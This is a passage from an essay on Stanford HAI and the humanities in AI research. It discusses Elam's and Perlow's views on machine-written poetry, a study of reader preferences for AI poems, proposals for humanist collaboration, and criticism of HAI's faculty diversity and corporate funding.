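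The word "optimize" in Elam's title raises a separate issue, because optimizing something requires a quantity to increase or reduce. A delivery company can measure how long a route takes, but nobody agrees on a measure for poems. Elam also thinks that the time an artist spends on a work has value in itself. She contrasts this with the view of Reid Hoffman, a technology investor who has praised AI for its ability to "blitzscale" creative work, producing symphonies and novels at unprecedented speed. Finishing a novel in a minute is not an improvement if part of the point of writing it is what the writer discovers along the way.

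### Perlow's objection

In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, Seth Perlow (2024) criticizes humanists who defend poetry by arguing that machine-written poems lack something. His poet friends concede that language models can write poems on demand but insist that the results lack style, emotion, creativity, "or something". Perlow thinks this reaction assumes too flattering a view of human writers. People also get their language from texts they have read, and the system of language shapes what they can think.

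The defense also has a practical weakness, because the next model may produce whatever quality someone says AI lacks. Elam avoids this problem when she talks about how a poem came to exist, since no future model can change how Angelou wrote hers. She is more vulnerable to it when she treats creativity as something that belongs to people by nature.

Perlow later concedes part of his friends' point. Now that software can produce competent text in any quantity, he wants critics to go back to asking what makes art good, as long as they avoid "politically backward ideas about the human, the creative, the authentic". That leaves humanists with plenty to do, whether or not machine verse is bad.

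He also gives a more practical reason to involve them. Engineers increasingly control language models with ordinary sentences, and the results can be as ambiguous as literature. Perlow cites the computer scientist Matt Welsh, who described a function that tells a model to rewrite any text so that it is suitable for children, then challenged an audience of programmers to write an algorithm that did the same. Writing such an instruction doesn't require a literature degree, but people who study interpretation have thought harder than most about what "suitable" might mean.

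On copyright, Perlow disagrees sharply with Elam, who objects when companies train systems on people's images without consent or payment. He considers the new enthusiasm for copyright reactionary, and asks how training a model differs in principle from reading books in a library and leaving with what they contain. One obvious difference is that a model, unlike a reader, can supply millions of customers. The disagreement also shows that humanists included in a project may want different things from it.

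### What readers prefer

In a University of Pittsburgh study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by well-known poets with ChatGPT's imitations. Non-experts preferred the simpler AI poems, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports. This result counts against the expectation that ordinary readers will sense something missing in AI poetry.

Critics have found problems with both sets of poems. The human ones came from a website whose anonymous owners don't guarantee that its content is free of errors, according to Literary Hub, and only one of the poets was alive. The dead poets included Chaucer, so some readers may have been choosing modern English over Middle English. One of the AI "Chaucer" poems quoted the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. According to *GPT Poetry*, a critique of the study, all but two of the other 49 AI poems used a regular iambic or trochaic meter.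 Only one of the imitations of Walt Whitman, who is famous for free verse, lacked a regular meter.

Elam's remark about optimization is most persuasive here. A company could train a model to raise readers' ratings. If the ratings came from people like those in the study, the company might well get more poems with the steady beat and obvious meaning those readers like. New poetry as unconventional as Whitman's was would score badly.

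The experiment doesn't test Elam's claims about history and process, because a rating of the finished poem doesn't measure how it was made. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn told the American Academy that using AI removes the pleasure of discovery, which helps artists learn and grow as they try new techniques, and she could be right even if every reader preferred the AI poem.

Holyoak (2026), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, compares how a person wrote a poem with how a language model generated one from the same prompt. With one poet and one poem, the study can't show what is typical of either, but it examines the kind of difference in process that Elam cares about.

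### What a laboratory could act on

*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) turns the general case for participation into suggestions for AI researchers. It makes eight claims, such as "Models make words, but people make meaning", and gives a suggestion with each. Klein, Martin and colleagues first circulated the paper in February 2025.

A laboratory could adopt several of the suggestions without changing its worldview. It could record the date, genre and origin of the books in its training data, and publish an essay on how it collected them and what they leave out. Researchers who say a model understands a culture could specify whether they mean a group of people or the works those people produce. A laboratory could also check whether it has permission before using a community's language data. Te Hiku Media, for example, has developed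 a license that keeps its language data and model under Māori control. The main obstacle to better records is that companies rarely disclose what they train on, and copyright lawsuits discourage them from doing so.

Klein and colleagues also recommend asking whether a small model would do the job better, and sometimes it would. For example, Ted Underwood and collaborators are training a model only on nineteenth-century English writing so that they can run counterfactual experiments on the past, which modern text would spoil. But large general models have kept improving across most tasks, so a company has little reason to make this a general rule.

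Other suggestions are harder to use. It is unclear what an engineer would do differently after being asked to "identify your role in the larger mechanism of capitalism". Klein and colleagues also want researchers to stop chasing a "representative" dataset, because every dataset encodes a perspective. They are right that no dataset represents everyone, but taken literally, this would be bad advice for medical imaging, which depends on diverse training data.

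Their terms for collaboration are the most useful part of the paper. Humanities scholars should join at the beginning of a project, receive credit as co-authors, and hold leadership positions in programs presented as dealing with history or culture. Grants should pay for their time, students and staff, as they do for technical researchers. Klein and colleagues point out that humanities scholars teach more and earn less, so unpaid collaboration is a greater burden on them. These terms address Elam's complaint about who does the work of translation, and outsiders can check whether a project has met them.

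A laboratory's choice of humanists would also matter. Philosophy accounted for 11 percent of the papers in a retrospective of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, and was the only humanities discipline large enough to have its own category. Klein and colleagues suspect that philosophers are welcome partly because they tend to generalize, as engineers do. A laboratory that hires an ethicist may therefore think it has included the humanities when nobody there studies literature, art or history.

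None of this quite establishes that humanists should be equals. The case is easy to make for a project on poetry or historical archives, where their knowledge is central, but much weaker for a team trying to make chips run faster. Decisions about what AI products are for depend on values, which technical training doesn't settle, but a literary scholar has no special right to settle them for the people who will use the products. Elam would like those people to be involved too. She calls participatory design, in which everyone with a stake in a technology helps create it, "admirable", but doubts that technologists can simply set aside the power and status they now have. Funding and co-authorship would reduce that imbalance in a research project, but they wouldn't give a humanist a vote on whether a company releases a product.

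## What "human-centered" means, and criticism of HAI's use of it

HAI uses "human-centered" in at least three senses. The term can mean that AI helps people do things instead of replacing them, that researchers study how AI affects people, or that people from many fields decide what to build. An institute can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Elam cares most about who decides, which is also what HAI's critics have complained about most.

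### HAI's definitions

At its launch, Stanford HAI committed itself to studying and forecasting AI's "human impact" and guiding AI's development accordingly. Its mission statement, which the grants directory GrantForward reproduced in 2025, adds that AI should be "inspired by human intelligence" and "designed to augment, not replace, people". The launch publicity also made a prominent promise about who would make the decisions. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford's New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019), Fei-Fei Li said that "the creators of AI need to represent humanity". Stanford HAI's *About* page now says that the institute advances AI and data science "to improve the human condition", a broader aim that rules out very little.

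These aims can conflict. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) lists three research priorities: human impact, augmenting human capabilities, and "intelligence", meaning better AI techniques. One "intelligence" project aims to build machines that reach scientific understanding the way people do. Such a machine is human-centered in the sense that it is modeled on people, but it could replace scientists just as easily as augment them.

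There is even less agreement outside HAI. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) collected 81 definitions and reduced them to 26 attributes, including empathy. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, considers the label close to empty because AI always takes over some part of human thinking and so always involves people. Guest prefers to ask how a technology affects the skills of the person using it. A calculator saves time for an adult who can already add, but it can stop a child from learning to. It augments the adult and, in Guest's terms, "displaces" the child's own thinking. Whether a product augments people therefore depends on who uses it as well as on its design.

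James Landay, HAI's director, has a more demanding definition. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) reports his argument that AI must be centered on users, communities and society. Under this definition, the designers of a court's risk score would have to consider defendants and their neighborhoods as well as the judge who uses the score. But the designers could consider all of these people and still make every decision themselves.

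*Problematizing "Empowerment" in HCAI* (2023) raises a similar problem with the promise to "empower" users. The promise implies that power is something designers hand down and that users have already lost the choice to refuse. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that human life is essentially political and that work on human-centered AI should take this into account.

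### Elam on the word "human"

Elam argues that designers who put "the human" at the center usually have a particular kind of human in mind. In her *Daedalus* essay, she traces this habit to the world's fairs that impressed Henry Adams. The fairs exhibited peoples as well as machines. Chicago's 1893 fair had "ethnic villages", and the exhibitions ranked people by race on a scale of progress, which implied that some were more human than others. A display of African American achievement at the 1900 Paris fair was meant to counter such stereotypes, but Elam notes that it also reflected how much people's standing depended on showing their race's progress.

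She concludes that technology came to represent progress partly by contrast with the arts and with nonwhite people. She insists that the fairs are an antecedent of AI, not just an analogy for it. The resemblance is clear, but she doesn't trace how the idea got from the fairgrounds to today's laboratories. She also offers little evidence that most technology companies rely "unquestioningly" on Enlightenment models of the human. But her argument doesn't really need this history, because anyone designing a product has to make some assumptions about its users.

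Elam takes the more general point from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, whom she calls a major influence on the essay. Wynter argues that Western thought "overrepresents" one version of humanity, the white Western man, as if he were the only imaginable kind of human. If Wynter is right, adding more kinds of people to a dataset won't be enough, because developers may still compare everyone with him.

The disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson calls the presumed standard person the "normate". Elam describes this person as white, cisgender, middle-class, and physically and cognitively able. The normate has influenced medicine, civil rights law, schools and buildings, and Elam thinks it still affects which technologies people develop and expect to sell.

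*Recoding CripTech*, an exhibition curated by Lindsey Felt and Vanessa Chang, is hard to judge by any single standard. ("Crip" is a reclaimed insult that now names a political and cultural identity.) Two of the works Elam mentions, M Eifler's *Prosthetic Memory* and *Masking Machine*, use AI. Elam thinks they change what words like "optimization" and "functionality" mean when a technology is supposed to augment people.

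Augmentation needs a baseline, which is a difficulty for HAI. The maker of a memory aid, for example, has to decide whether it should help people remember as much as the average person does, or only what they want to keep. A maker who has the normate in mind will see the average as the obvious goal. The curators instead want disabled artists to "redefine design, aesthetics and the relationship between user and interface".

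This is a good argument against having one picture of the normal user, but not against standards in general. Blind people, for example, benefit when every website follows the same rules for screen readers. Some engineers at HAI have also moved away from the single standard user without using Elam's vocabulary. HAI gave the computer scientist Michael Bernstein a grant for "Decision Systems that Reflect Minority Perspectives". In 2022, Landay, Bernstein and others published a system that lets communities lead their own investigations of harmful algorithms.

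Elam criticizes the AI industry and the way people talk about AI. Although she was an associate director of HAI when the essay came out, it mentions the institute only in her author's note and in a citation of her comment to the White House. Her objection to the word "impact" also applies to HAI's phrase "human impact", but she aimed it at AI policy and philanthropy. She came closest to commenting on HAI at her appointment, when she spoke of improving its understanding of the "human". She was offering to help, though her remark implies that the institute still had work to do. Other people criticized HAI directly.

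### The faculty list of March 2019

Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, had promised to put humanists and social scientists alongside the people developing AI. The first complaint came within days of the launch, when Quartz's *Stanford's new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech's biggest problems* reported that of the 121 faculty members HAI first announced, more than 100 appeared to be white and most were men.

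Chad Loder, a cybersecurity executive, then noticed that no one on the list was Black, according to Gizmodo's *Stanford's New Institute to Ensure AI Is 'Representative of Humanity'*. Gizmodo counted 72 white men among the 114 names, or 63 percent. After its reporter emailed Stanford, HAI added Juliana Bidadanure, an assistant professor of philosophy. She had spoken at the institute's opening event that week, but HAI had left her off its website.

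In the Guardian article *'Bias deep inside the code'* (Levin, 2019), the statistician Kristian Lum worried that HAI's other stated values might also be "empty PR spin". Rumman Chowdhury, who then led work on responsible AI at Accenture, told Quartz that women of color had been making these arguments for years, and that the sudden enthusiasm for "human-centric AI" could erase their contribution.

HAI accepted the basic criticism. It told Gizmodo that "we're not where we should be" and that diversity was a top priority in recruiting 20 new faculty members. It also pointed to its partnership with AI4All, a nonprofit that introduces students from underrepresented groups to AI. A spokesperson told Quartz that 30 percent of the leadership team were women.

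Both outlets seem to have judged race by appearance, which Elam objects to when software does it. That makes the exact percentages unreliable, but small errors wouldn't change the result much. HAI had invited the comparison by saying that AI's creators "must be broadly representative of humanity". A list of professors at one rich university couldn't meet that standard, whatever their race, because they all have much the same job.

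HAI later did some work addressing the complaint. By 2021–22 it offered a graduate fellowship in technology and racial equity with Stanford's race and ethnicity center. Stanford HAI reports that Jazmia Henry, a fellow in a related program for practitioners, built an open collection of more than 141,000 African American Vernacular English words for developers of language models. Such work is a more useful response than correcting a web page, although fellows have much less say over the institute than its directors do.

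### Katz and company money

In *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), Yarden Katz makes a much broader accusation. Katz regards AI as a "technology of whiteness", a vague idea that experts keep redefining to serve those in power. Katz argues that university institutes that study AI's ethics give the industry a "progressive veneer", with companies supplying money and technical prestige and academics making the enterprise look critical.

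The book says little about Stanford in particular, but some of it is easy to check. Katz objects to Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, being on HAI's advisory board, and Stanford HAI's *Stephen Schwarzman* page lists him as a member of the advisory council. Katz also counted five Google employees and two Microsoft employees among the institute's first 19 distinguished fellows. Stanford HAI's *Distinguished Fellows* page lists Susan Dumais and Eric Horvitz from Microsoft, several people from Google, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

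These facts show that technology companies had a prominent role at HAI, but not that they altered anyone's findings. Katz's claim about academic critics is hard to test, because anything they publish against the industry can count as part of the veneer. Elam doesn't fit the claim neatly. While she held a post at HAI, she cited *Artificial Whiteness* approvingly for its attack on claims that AI is universal, but didn't mention its discussion of HAI.

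John Etchemendy, then HAI's co-director, wrote in HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019) that the institute would raise money from federal research funds, foundations, individual donors, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants so that it wouldn't depend on any one source. "No outside entities set our research agenda or determine its outcome or dissemination," he wrote. He also thought it essential to represent companies' views fairly alongside those of their critics, because companies would have the most direct influence on how AI affects people.

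The institute's offers to companies are hard to square with the part about the agenda. According to Stanford HAI's brochure *HAI Founding Members Program*, a $5 million annual membership gives a company access to a yearly fund of $1.155 million for research and other activities across Stanford that match its own AI priorities. A cheaper program, which Stanford HAI (2022) described to prospective members, came with research "tokens" worth $85,000 each that members could spend on projects that fit their "priorities and corporate agendas".

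The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* reports that Stanford's corporate affiliate programs must share their results widely and let faculty choose their topics and methods. A company therefore can't dictate or suppress a conclusion. It can still choose which of the professors' topics to fund, and it is unlikely to prioritize a history of racial categories.

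Companies direct fairly small sums in this way. In 2021–22 the founding members' program distributed almost $1.5 million, while HAI issued $11.1 million in research grants of its own, according to Stanford HAI. But $6 million of that $11.1 million came from a gift by Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee, and another $3.2 million was cloud computing credit, mostly from Google. Less than $2 million was seed money for new collaborations between disciplines.

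Hoffman also chaired HAI's advisory council. Elam rejects the investor's enthusiasm for "blitzscaling" symphonies and novels, so her criticism includes one of the institute's main patrons.

HAI's best answer on research ethics is its Ethics and Society Review, which requires researchers to reflect on the ethics of their work as a condition of funding. By 2021–22 it was part of the institute's grant programs, and the six projects that won Hoffman-Yee grants in August 2022 went through both it and a faculty review. The timing is right because researchers have to think about possible harm while they can still change their plans, but by then they have already chosen the question. The review can improve a proposal without giving an artist or an affected community any part in deciding what to study.

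### The humanities' share of HAI

Etchemendy is now a senior fellow, so HAI no longer has a philosopher at its head. Of the twelve faculty associate directors on Stanford HAI's list in November 2026, seven work mainly in science, engineering or statistics, and three come from economics, law and international security. The other two are Ge Wang, in music, and Rob Reich, a professor of social ethics with a courtesy appointment in philosophy. The institute's merger with a data science initiative may explain some of the tilt toward the sciences.

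The share of the grants that goes to humanists is harder to determine. Stanford HAI's *Support HAI* page gives a total of more than 348 supported faculty members. The 2022 report sorts recipients by school, which doesn't separate out humanists because Stanford puts English and physics in the same school.

The large grants of August 2022, which gave six teams $2.75 million each, are more informative. One team set out to encode "societal values" into social media algorithms, and Stanford HAI described its members as social science, engineering and policy researchers. Social scientists can measure which values people hold and how a change to a news feed affects them. But the team also has to decide what counts as a societal value and what to do when values conflict, and philosophers and historians have long studied both problems. Elam's complaint fits this project better than it fits HAI as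 a whole.

Humanists were more visible among the fellows. Of the 17 that HAI listed for 2021–22, three held ethics fellowships and one, Rashaad Newsome, was a visiting artist. One of the ethics fellows, Kathleen Creel, wrote and taught ethics material for computer science courses, which gave her a chance to influence future engineers. Her work also fits the suspicion of Klein and colleagues that computing researchers find it easier to make room for ethics than for literature or history.

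The main events in HAI's 2022 report covered subjects such as health, the economy, national security and sustainability, and none was about the arts. Elam's full-day symposium on the arts followed the next spring. In November 2026, Stanford HAI used "Arts, Humanities" as one of five topic labels for an article on its fall conference, but its summary of the discussions mentioned only governance, work and education.
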